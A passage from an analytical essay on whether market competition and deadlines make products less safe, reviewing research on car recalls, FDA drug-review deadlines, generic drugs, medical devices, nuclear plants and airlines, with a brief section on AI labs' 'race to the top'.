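Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the result for cars in a paper of the same title and challenged it. According to Stephan (2018), *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, they reclassified some of the data and dropped recalls that came too close together, so that a fall caused by one would not be counted against the next. This left 29 of the 63 recalls from 1975 to 1981. The average fall shrank from 2.48% to 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance, and rivals showed no significant loss either. A sample of 29 could easily miss a modest effect, but the large penalty for car recalls clearly depended on how researchers handled overlapping events.

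Stephan's own study, an undergraduate thesis, examined 201 recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016. The average change in share price ranged from a fall of 0.07% to a rise of 0.3%, depending on the period measured, and was never statistically significant. Stephan suggests that investors now expect recalls and allow for them in advance. However, UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have Better Reliability Than U.S. Cars* reports that Barber and Darrough, two researchers there, found notable average losses to shareholders from recalls by six American and Japanese carmakers. Across products, Astvansh and colleagues list average penalties from 0.24% to 17.36%, along with studies that found no reaction or even a gain, and nobody had yet combined them in a meta-analysis. These results are consistent with heavy penalties for rare and frightening failures and light ones for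 routine recalls.

The argument also requires that rivalry make the penalty larger, which none of the above shows. The most direct evidence comes from *The Liability of Good Reputation*, a study of American car recalls from 1975 to 1999. Carmakers with better reputations suffered larger losses when they recalled a product, as Klein and Leffler would expect, since these firms had more to lose. The losses were smaller for carmakers with few rivals of equal standing, presumably because their customers had fewer alternatives. But the pressure does not seem to work quickly. Barber and Darrough found that American carmakers had significantly higher recall rates than their Japanese competitors over about 20 years and were not closing the gap in quality.

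Even a large reputational penalty can also be too small to make firms take enough care. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2021) models a market in which buyers take a recall as a sign that the firm has been making little effort, so its price drops and then recovers until the next defect. Fitted to data from makers of transport equipment, the model implies that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value, and that welfare is only 26% of what it would be if buyers could write the maker's effort into a contract. In the 2020 working paper, closing that gap takes a tax on each recall equal to 60% of an average firm's value, along with a production subsidy. These figures depend heavily on the model, which uses the ratio of 12 that Jarrell and Peltzman found for drugs, not vehicles.

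### Sharing the blame

Carmakers can reduce the penalty by choosing when to announce a recall. Car recalls tend to come in clusters, as described earlier, which weakens the link between a fault and its maker's reputation even when everyone knows who made the car. *Hiding in the Herd* found that an average of 7.6 recalls followed the first in a cluster. Followers gained less protection the longer they waited after the first announcement. The firm that went first faced a larger penalty the longer it had been since the previous cluster ended.

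Heavier punishment by investors could make this worse, since the gain from hiding rises with the penalty for going first. In an article from the Mendoza School of Business, Wowak, who co-wrote the study, proposes instead that the regulator make carmakers report the date they first learned of a defect. Investors could then see the delay and punish it separately from the defect.

### Selling first and fixing later

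Supporters of competition can also argue that releasing a product with known or likely faults is sometimes the right choice. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) makes this case for software. Writing a patch costs roughly the same whether a thousand people install it or a million, so a firm with a large market has reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and spend more on repairs afterwards. In their model, a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, given what users lose by waiting.

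Suppose one more month of testing would remove a batch of faults but deprive users of $3 million in benefits. If the firm releases now, the faults do $1 million of harm before the patches arrive, and the patches cost $500,000 to write. Early release is better by $1.5 million. If the same faults did $4 million of harm, waiting would be better by $1.5 million. But a firm that does not pay for the harm compares only its revenue with the $500,000 cost of the patches, and it would release early in both cases.

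Physical products are harder to repair than software. For a million users, the patches in this example cost 50 cents each, whereas General Motors' car repairs averaged $35 each in 1982. Owners also have to bring the car in. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (Pagiavlas, Kalaignanam and colleagues, 2021) cites the American regulator's estimate that 40% of recalled vehicles on the road remain unrepaired. And no repair helps someone the fault has already injured. The argument therefore works best for faults that are cheap to fix, appear quickly and do little harm before they are fixed.

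AI labs can fix only some problems after release. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, more easily than most software firms can. But labs cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded or take back dangerous instructions that a model has given out.

### The "race to the top" among AI labs

Anthropic, an AI lab founded by former OpenAI staff, has long argued that a safety-conscious developer can start a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the idea is to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example". Amodei's example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Some recruits chose Anthropic because of this work, and Amodei encouraged them to tell the other labs why. Those labs then set up their own interpretability teams. Anthropic lost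 a hiring advantage, but more people were working on the problem, and the company had a reason to look for the next improvement.

This is a reputation argument in which employees as well as customers choose between labs, and the labs' publications give it some support. Anthropic released a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released one within nine months, though labs have since revised theirs.

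Critics reply that a lab has to stay close to the front for its example to matter, so it must keep releasing strong models and becomes one more competitor in the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team usually raises the risk of disaster. Rivals also may not copy a lab's restraint. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) credited Anthropic with holding back its chatbot, Claude, to avoid setting off "frantic corner-cutting". The rush began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

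Klein and Leffler's conditions help explain why some practices spread more easily than others. Recruits and customers can see a research team or a published policy, and rivals can copy either without delaying a product. They can't easily see how long a lab spent testing a model. Customers may also care little about what the tests would have found. If a model gives them good answers, they have little reason to stop using it over a danger that would mostly fall on other people.

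## The view that deadlines and weak review do the harm

Customers can rarely tell how thoroughly a company has tested a product, so for drugs, aircraft and some other goods, a government agency examines the evidence before anything goes on sale. The third view of release races blames weak review at this stage more than competition between makers. It holds that reviewers with too little time or authority approve faulty products that more careful reviewers would have stopped. Weak review can also mean letting an aircraft maker's own employees certify parts of its design, but the best-studied case is the FDA's review of new drugs, where the problem is time.

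A company normally finishes its main clinical trials before it asks the FDA for approval, so a short review does not shorten the trials. FDA staff check the results in an application that can run to 100,000 pages, then decide whether to approve the drug and, if so, at what doses, for which patients and with what warnings. According to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), reviewers in a hurry may approve a drug that they should have rejected, or approve a useful one at an unsafe dose or without a warning about other medicines that make it dangerous.

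### How the review clocks work

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs and use the money to hire more staff. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines for deciding on applications, known as review clocks. According to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007), by 1997 the FDA had to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months, and on 90% of priority applications, which are for drugs that promise a significant advance, within 6 months. A second law in 1997 gradually cut the 12-month limit to 10 months by 2002.

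The FDA had a financial reason to meet these targets. The fee programme lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and the agency risked losing it if reviews ran late. By 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

The targets count a decision as late whether it misses the deadline by a day or a year. Reviewers therefore have a strong incentive to finish in the eleventh month of a 12-month clock, but much less reason to hurry by the thirteenth. Carpenter and colleagues expected this to make approvals bunch just before the deadline and become scarce just after it.

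To test this, Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance each month that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. A simple count of approvals would mislead, because fewer applications remain as the months pass. If 60 drugs are waiting at the start of month 12 and the FDA approves 30 of them that month, the chance is 50%. If it approves 3 of the remaining 30 in month 13, the chance is 10%. They compared these chances before and after the laws changed, and found that the deadlines had made approvals pile up just before the time limit.

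Bunching before a deadline is not necessarily harmful, since many people finish their work just before it is due without doing it badly. The deadline also requires only a decision, so a reviewer with doubts could meet it by rejecting the drug.

### The dispute over near-deadline approvals

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared the FDA's near-deadline drug approvals with its other approvals in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the other drugs.

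The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter conceded that the study had omitted four or five boxed warnings, but said that many were also missing from the agency's own records. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo, and stood by his conclusion. KFF Health News reported the revised figures, which covered drugs that reached the market between 1993 and 2005. Of 88 near-deadline drugs, 15% had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

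Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The original 3% would have been about 7 drugs, so roughly four extra cases reduced the ratio from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. The link remained after the corrections, but it is based on so few drugs that the revised gap of 10 percentage points could, by a simple calculation, be anywhere between 2 and 18.

In a 2012 follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and three other political scientists found spikes in approvals at exactly 6 and 10 months, and again linked deadlines to later safety problems. Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the follow-up left out obvious confounders and that its data contained several clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added controls, the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically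 significant".

Carpenter and colleagues can show that drugs approved just before the deadline did worse, but it is harder to show that the deadline was the reason. Reviewers may approve the clear cases early and leave the borderline ones for the final weeks, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody hurried. The comparison with drugs approved after the deadline partly answers this objection. Those drugs should have been at least as difficult to review, yet they found that drugs approved just before the deadline had a substantially different record from those approved just after it. But reviewers also choose which drugs to delay past the deadline, so the two groups may differ in ways that are missing from the data.

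The FDA economists can show that the link between deadlines and safety problems depends on which records and controls a researcher uses, but serious problems are too rare for them to show that deadlines are harmless. If hurrying doubled the rate of such problems from 5% to 10%, a study of 88 near-deadline drugs and 226 others would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Each control variable also makes a small sample less informative. The FDA economists were defending their own agency and Carpenter his own earlier result, so a separate team's findings deserve somewhat more weight.

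### Fast reviews and hurried ones

Downing and colleagues provide such findings. Their 222 drugs overlap with Carpenter's for 2001 to 2005, but they followed the drugs for longer, a median of 11.7 years, and also counted milder problems. They recorded 123 safety events: 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only 3 withdrawals. The rates given earlier are adjusted for other characteristics, such as drug type and the disease treated. They were 1.90 times as high after near-deadline approval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05) and 0.46 times as high after a review of under 200 days (0.24 to 0.87).

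The drugs with the shortest reviews had the fewest problems, which suggests that short reviews are not dangerous in themselves. The risk seems to depend partly on whether reviewers stop because they have answered their questions or because time has run out.

The two categories overlap, because a priority review that ends in approval at the end of its 6-month clock both finishes near the deadline and takes under 200 days. If the two effects multiply, as they do in a standard model of event rates, the adjusted figures imply the following rates relative to a longer review that ended well away from the deadline.

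| Length of review | Away from the deadline | Near the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 days or more | 1 | 1.90 |
| Under 200 days | 0.46 | 0.87 |

A priority drug that just met its deadline would therefore have about the same rate as a slowly reviewed drug that was not close to missing a deadline. The confidence intervals are wide, so the true figure could be well above or below 0.87.

Comparing quick reviews with near-deadline ones can exaggerate the harm that deadlines do, because easy cases tend to go through quickly. Suppose reviewers need 5 months for an easy drug application and 13 for a hard one, but must decide within 10. Suppose also that safety problems later affect 10% of easy drugs, 20% of hard drugs that get a full review and 30% of hard drugs whose review is cut short. A researcher would see problems in 10% of the quickly reviewed drugs and 30% of the near-deadline ones.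 The deadline would account for only half of that gap, since 20% of the hard drugs would have had problems even after a full review. Giving reviewers three more months for hard applications would reduce safety problems, but delaying easy ones would not.

Others read the evidence on short reviews differently. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals*, a study of 146 new uses for existing drugs, cites earlier work that associates shorter reviews with more safety actions after approval. But the rushed reviews alone could produce that overall association.

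### Approvals before holidays and month-ends

All of these studies concern a formal clock that starts when a company applies. A company that races to apply before its rival starts the clock sooner, so competition could still influence the timing. Cohen and colleagues studied dates that neither companies nor the law had set. Their data cover 3,312 American approvals between 1980 and 2016 and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014.

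December had 15% of the year's approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. American approvals were about 45% more common in the last ten days of a month than in either of the other ten-day periods. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not abroad, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe.

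Formal review deadlines differ between countries and do not fall in December. The FDA reports its output by a financial year that ends in September, which would give it a reason to hurry in September instead. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers like to finish pending work before a natural break. Reviewers approved more drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. In the United States, drugs approved in the last ten days of a month had a similar excess. When December's share of the year's approvals rose by 9 percentage points, adverse reports per drug approved in the United States that month rose by about 10%. This is what one would expect if a heavier workload led to more careless reviews.

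Reports of adverse effects, like those on medical devices, don't show how many patients used the product, but the American result held when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for how widely each drug was used. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others, which counts against the idea that regulators save the hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs due for a decision in December, which were ordinary applications submitted in February and priority ones submitted in June, had no more adverse reports than the rest. This is evidence against the idea that companies timed risky applications to fall due that month.

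The results are less uniform than a single figure of 20% suggests. With the fullest set of controls, the American estimate for December is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. The European estimate for month-ends is about 8% and is also significant only at that level. The dates are less reliable outside the United States, where Cohen and colleagues used the first date on which a drug was either registered or launched, so some of the surge abroad may reflect companies' marketing plans. The American dates come from the FDA.

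Cohen and colleagues made a rough estimate of the deaths involved. American and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved in another month has about 1,200 adverse reports. If December drugs have 20% more, that adds roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6% of these involve a death, which gives around 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions give totals as high as 9,000. These figures assume that the drug caused every reported death, although doctors and patients report suspected reactions. They also leave out the many reactions that go unreported.

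Reviewers in a hurry approve drugs even though they could reject them just as quickly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because approvals are easier to defend in the short run. A regulator can point to the number of drugs it has approved, but nobody sees the injuries that a rejection prevented. Companies and patients also protest at once when the FDA turns a drug down, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

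They propose two remedies. The first is a monthly cap on approvals, set at twice the regulator's average over the previous eleven months. By their figures, the cap would do little in a typical American year, because December has 15.1% of approvals and the other months average 7.7%, which puts December just under the limit. Elsewhere, December has almost three times the average of the other months, so the cap would force regulators to postpone many decisions. The second remedy is a "holding-tank", in which drugs approved just before a year-end, month-end or holiday would wait for a second look afterwards. This resembles the minimum waiting periods discussed later, but applies only when reviewers are most likely to have rushed.

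Rivals don't determine when Thanksgiving or the end of the month falls, so these results are good evidence that a reviewer's own timetable can cause harm without a release race. They don't show that the timetable matters more than competition, because Carpenter, Downing and Cohen didn't measure how many rivals each drug company had.

### What faster approval gained

A slower review also leads to deaths if it delays a drug that works. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the user-fee laws was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, counting benefits to patients and profits to drug companies. At $100,000 per year of life, that is equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. The paper estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost because of drugs that companies submitted under the new review deadlines and later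 withdrew for safety reasons.

On these figures, even the smallest gain is two and a half times the greatest harm, but two problems make the comparison less secure. The life-years gained were converted from a sum of money, part of which went to companies, rather than counted from patients who lived longer. The upper limit on harm covers only withdrawn drugs, and withdrawals were just 3 of the 123 safety events that Downing and colleagues recorded. A drug that stays on sale with a new boxed warning may have injured many people before the FDA added the warning.

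Still, allowing more time to review every drug could easily do more harm than good. The estimated harm from hurried December reviews should not be counted against the benefits of the user-fee laws either, because reviewers also rush to finish pending applications in countries with quite different rules. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if regulators are generally too cautious, a hurried approval may even help patients on balance. But it would be strange to apply a looser standard only to drugs that happen to come up for review before a holiday.

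The user-fee laws combined money for reviewers with a hard deadline, and the estimate by Philipson and colleagues does not separate their effects. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the extra staff could have produced some of the gain under a different kind of target. Carpenter and colleagues point out that Congress could have set an average review time instead of a deadline for each drug. Under an average of 8 months, reviewers could spend 14 months on a hard application if they finished two easy ones in 5 months each. They would still feel pressure to work quickly, but missing a set date on one drug would not count as a failure.

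### The one-to-two-month vouchers

In June 2025, the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers, which promised a few selected drugs a decision in one to two months. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) gives the normal time as 10 to 12 months. A drug could qualify by meeting one of five national priorities, such as an unmet medical need, manufacture in the United States or affordability.

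The FDA's official description, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, states that approval standards remain the same. Some of the time saved was supposed to come from rolling review, in which a company submits parts of its application as it completes them. Reviewers can then start before the two-month clock does, so they may have more than two months to work.

Seven current or recently departed agency employees gave the Associated Press (2026) a more worrying account, describing confusion and pressure to skip steps. When Eli Lilly applied for approval of a weight-loss pill, its executives expected a decision within two months. That left no room for the usual 60-day check that an application is complete. Lilly asked for one week, and the agency settled on two. According to one person involved, data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, but a senior official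 told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

These employees spoke anonymously, and the health department maintained that its reviews met a high scientific standard. But the Associated Press reported that two senior officials declined to take responsibility for approvals under the programme because they doubted its legality. A fifth of the drug centre's staff had left within a year, so the new deadlines took effect when reviewers had less time to spare. The Associated Press also reported that a committee of senior leaders voted on approvals and staff reviewers did not, whereas the FDA says the centre responsible for the drug makes the decision.

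Outside critics objected to the speed as well as the politics. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre in 2025, argued that the programme should aim for efficient reviews instead of fast ones (Bloomberg Law, *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*, 2026). In a letter published for a public hearing in June, the consumer group CSPI (2026) warned that the timeline endangered consumers and that political priorities were influencing the choice of drugs. Dan Troy, a former chief lawyer at the FDA, told the Associated Press that the law gives the commissioner wide discretion over how the agency handles reviews.

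The Lilly case also makes it harder to separate the effects of review deadlines from those of competition between drug makers. Lilly competes with Novo Nordisk to sell obesity drugs, and both companies received vouchers after agreeing to cut prices. Lilly then pressed for a shorter check of its application. Whatever Lilly's motive, a company that fears a rival has good reason to do the same, and if the regulator agrees, competition has shortened the check.

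Reviewers did not always keep to the target. In January 2026, Reuters reported that four of at least seven reviews then under way had slipped. Sanofi was seeking approval to use its diabetes drug Tzield in a new group of patients, and the FDA delayed the review by more than a month after reports of serious side effects and a death. It delayed its review of Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder by two weeks because of questions about the trial data and the risk of abuse. Two regulatory experts found the delays reassuring because they showed that reviewers could still stop to investigate. A target is much less dangerous if reviewers can miss it when they find a problem.

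The length of the successful reviews is harder to establish, because the FDA's programme page gives only the approval dates. The first approval, for an antibiotic, came on 9 December 2025, 54 days after the agency issued its first vouchers. McGovern, drawing on Reuters reporting, says the programme brought approval forward by eight months or more for several drugs. By 12 November 2026, the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs.

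The pilot programme may already be over. On that date, Reuters cited unnamed sources as saying that the FDA had shelved it, but the health department said it was continuing. The agency had issued no new vouchers since Marty Makary, the commissioner who created them, left in May. Career scientists had resumed control of the timetables for the nine drugs still in the programme.

The safety record of these drugs will be hard to interpret. Staff chose some of the early ones because they could review them quickly, so the programme may look safe for the same reason that Downing's fastest reviews did. Twelve drugs is also a very small sample. In Downing's sample, 31% of new drugs had a safety event within ten years, which would be about four of the twelve. If the vouchers doubled the underlying rate of safety events, we would expect about six, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of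 two.

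## Whether defects rose where competition increased

Researchers have measured competition and later failures in several industries, including generic drugs, medical devices, nuclear power and airlines, with conflicting results. Most of these studies examine price competition, so they test whether commercial pressure in general makes products less safe. Only the research on medical devices also measures how quickly companies released new products.

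### Price competition in generic drugs

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made it much easier to sell copies of existing drugs in the United States. The maker of a copy, or generic, has to show that its product is equivalent to the original, including in strength, dosage form and performance, but does not have to repeat the original's long clinical trials. Pharmacies and patients treat generics as interchangeable, so their makers compete mainly on price, and a factory that spends less on quality control can charge less.

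In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) measured product competition using the Orange Book, the FDA's register of approved drugs and their equivalents. They compared it with 939 recalls for manufacturing faults at 64 firms over 12 years, according to the Mendoza School of Business. More competition was associated with more recalls, and they suggest that competition may lead companies to relax their manufacturing standards.

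The result depends on how much discretion managers had over whether to recall a product. Greater competition was associated with more recalls for serious problems, where managers had little discretion, but fewer recalls for minor ones, where they had a lot. For example, a company that finds a dangerous contaminant in its pills has little choice but to recall them. If it finds a slightly smudged label, it could recall the batch or decide that nobody will be harmed.

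Both findings could have the same cause. In the hypothetical example below, strong competition increases the number of both serious and minor defects by half. Makers still issue recalls for every serious defect, but for only a quarter of minor defects, down from half.

| Competition | Serious defects | Minor defects | Serious recalls | Minor recalls | All recalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
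| Weak | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Strong | 15 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The total number of recalls does not change, so a study that counted only totals would miss the extra defects. The Mendoza article suggests that generic makers may be under-reporting the recalls they can avoid. Competition might instead have made minor faults rarer, but it is hard to see why cost pressure would do that while making serious faults more common.

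The main threat to the conclusion is that crowded markets may differ from others in ways that affect recalls. Popular drugs attract more makers, for example, and a company that produces more batches has more chances to produce a bad one. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but the number of competitors was not randomly assigned. The split between serious and minor recalls makes the result more convincing, because higher output alone should increase both.

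### Faster launches after a rival's recall

In 2005, Guidant recalled several of its best-selling implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, after patients died. It did not submit a new model to the FDA for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models soon after the recall. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) tested whether this pattern holds more generally.

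They collected data on the more serious American device recalls from 2003 to 2015. They also collected 16,456 applications to sell incremental devices, which closely resemble something already on the market, and 191 applications for major devices, which normally need clinical trials. For each application, they measured the days since the company's previous application of the same type. They then estimated how this gap varied with recalls by the company and its competitors over the previous two years, adjusting for differences between firms, products and years.

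Companies in the 2019 draft applied to sell an incremental device every 160 days on average. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' recalls shortened that interval by 42 days, or about a quarter. A later version, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, reports a reduction of just over two weeks, and only for publicly traded companies and those with a broad range of products. It also reports that a company's own recall delayed its next product by up to 43 days, at a cost of more than $10 million in revenue.

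Of the industries covered here, medical devices come closest to a release race. When a company withdraws a faulty device, hospitals need a replacement, and the first competitor to offer one can win their business. In the 2019 draft, competitors' responses to withdrawals were largest in markets with few competitors, where each had more to gain.

The later version also found no evidence that the timing of these applications predicted the quality of later products. This may be because companies did not shorten their tests. A company can reduce the gap between applications by assigning more engineers or bringing forward a product that is nearly ready. The companies that responded were also the ones most likely to have spare staff and money.

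The sample of major devices may also have been too small to reveal harm. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35% had been recalled. If companies had rushed half of the 191 major devices in the earlier sample, and rushing had raised the recall rate from 35% to 45%, a simple comparison would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

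Recalls are an imperfect measure of device quality. Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018) reports a behavioural study in which managers sometimes relied on doctors to notice and reject faulty devices, and some hesitated to recall a product until they understood the cause. Recall data may therefore under-represent the faults that doctors can see. The FDA's oversight of recalls also has limitations, and in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, told the agency to address them.

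### Nuclear plants and airlines after deregulation

Electricity deregulation comes closer to a natural experiment than either of these comparisons. Starting in the late 1990s, many American states stopped setting electricity prices to cover producers' costs. About half the country's nuclear reactors passed to independent companies that sold power at market prices, while utilities kept the others under price regulation. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

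In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same period. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes (a sign of malfunction), fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and their workers received less radiation. These reactors produced more electricity after the sales, which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

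In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman says the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare. A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), re-examined emergency shutdowns and corrected several problems with the data and methods used in this research. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence that competition made reactors safer is therefore weak, but neither analysis found that it made them more dangerous.

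Hausman's explanation is that the new owners lost more money when a reactor stopped. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, a 30-day shutdown costs the owner $14.4 million. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs has less to lose. This incentive applies only to faults that are likely to interrupt production, and it may disappear when a plant is about to close.

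Nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophic accident, so Hausman has to assume that reactors with fewer minor incidents are also less likely to have a catastrophic one. The law also limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, so market incentives alone would lead owners to invest too little in preventing one.

Airlines went through a similar change in 1978, when the federal government began to give up control of fares and routes but continued to regulate safety through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research, reports that accidents per million flights fell by 54% between the decade before deregulation and the decade after. Flying had been getting safer for many years, and it continued to do so at about the same rate. But deregulation applied to the whole industry, so there was no unaffected group of airlines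 for comparison, and better aircraft and air traffic control may have hidden some harm.

If airlines had neglected maintenance to save money, equipment failures should have caused a larger share of accidents. But Rose cites a study by Oster and Zorn in which accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, compared with 54% for all accidents. Another study, by Kennet, followed 42 jet engines and found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down. The airlines may have learned which maintenance they could safely delay.

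The safety record of new airlines is mixed. Between 1979 and 1986, according to one analysis that Rose cites, a passenger's risk of death was one in 870,000 flights on new airlines and one in 11.8 million on established ones. That comparison rests on only three fatal accidents, each at a different one of the 19 new airlines. When researchers counted all accidents, new airlines usually did no worse than established ones. One study found that their accident rate was less than half that of established airlines, perhaps because the FAA watched newcomers more closely.

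Competition may also have made crashes more costly for airlines. Borenstein and Zimmerman, whose work Rose also reviews, found that a fatal crash had almost no effect on demand for an airline while the government controlled fares. But after 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airlines involved lost bookings equal to about 10% to 15% of a month's traffic. Most of the loss came within two months, and the estimate is barely statistically significant at best. It is still some evidence that customers punish failure more when they have more choice, which the studies of share prices after recalls did not establish.

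### Thin profits and heavy debt

Competition could also affect safety indirectly, by leaving companies with less money. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared accidents at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

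That estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated relationship became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. It is therefore unlikely to be explained by lasting differences in management, which could make some airlines both more profitable and safer. Something that changed over time at individual airlines could still explain it.

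The link appeared strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample and absent at the largest, but the accident data were too sparse to confirm the difference. The contrast was clearer in reports of less serious incidents, which rose at small and medium-sized airlines when profits fell but declined at the largest. Airlines may differ in how much they report, but Rose argues that this would probably hide the effect at struggling airlines, which have reason to report less.

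Deregulation could have made some airlines less safe than they would otherwise have been, even as flying became safer overall. By Rose's estimates, if competition cut an airline's profit margin by 5 percentage points, its total accidents would rise by about 5% and its fatal accidents by over 15%. A 5% increase would be very hard to see in a period when the overall accident rate fell by half.

Madsen's later analysis of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*). Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers may be most tempted to cut costs when they are close to a target, much as FDA reviewers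 hurry when they can still meet a deadline. An airline with heavy losses is too far from its target to reach it, and may also attract more attention from inspectors.

Outside aviation, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more severe recalls. This could be because badly managed companies both borrow too much and make poor products, so Kini and colleagues also used two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries for reasons outside any one company's control. This provides stronger evidence for an effect of financial strain than simply comparing indebted companies with others.

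In the stopping model, a company that badly needs cash has a higher discount rate and so tests for less time. Distressed companies may also put off recalls they can't afford, in which case recall data understate the effect.

An earlier draft by the same researchers, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013), examined 816 recalls by publicly traded companies from 2006 to 2010, including recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods. Companies with larger market shares, or in industries that a few firms dominated, were more likely to have recalls. The researchers suggest that companies with market power can get away with lower quality. The draft is marked as preliminary, and company size may account for some of the result, since a firm that sells more products has more that can go wrong.

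This and the findings on generic drugs could both be right, although they appear to contradict each other. A carmaker or toy company with more rivals can try to win customers with better products and charge more for them. A generic drug maker has little chance of doing this because its product has to match the original and buyers expect all versions to be the same. Extra competition mostly rewards lower costs when companies can't use better quality to win customers or raise prices.

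### Why the results differ

Generic drug makers, reactor owners and airlines all faced more price competition, but serious failures clearly increased only among the drug makers, so price competition alone does not explain the difference. The companies differed more in how soon a fault would cost them money. A reactor owner loses income as soon as the plant stops. An airline at fault in a crash pays around $10 million more for insurance in total, in 1990 prices, according to one study that Rose reviews. A drug maker that ships a slightly substandard batch may lose nothing, because few patients could tell.

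Ishitani points out in *In Defense of the Middleman* that people who take generic drugs know unusually little about their quality and implicitly rely on wholesalers and retailers to choose good suppliers. Airline passengers hear about crashes but can't easily judge which airline is safer before one happens. In a chapter on airline competition, Savage argues that, partly for such reasons, mainstream airlines offer much the same level of safety and rarely compete on it openly. Customers may therefore influence aviation safety less than insurers, inspectors and the cost of losing an aircraft do.

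Medical devices fit this explanation less well. *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry* examined recalls from 2002 to 2005 and found no significant overall penalty from investors. Device makers therefore seem to have had little to fear from a recall, yet faster launches had no detectable effect on quality. Large profits may have helped companies afford faster development without cutting tests. Ball, Macher and Stern put the industry's gross margins at 80% or more.

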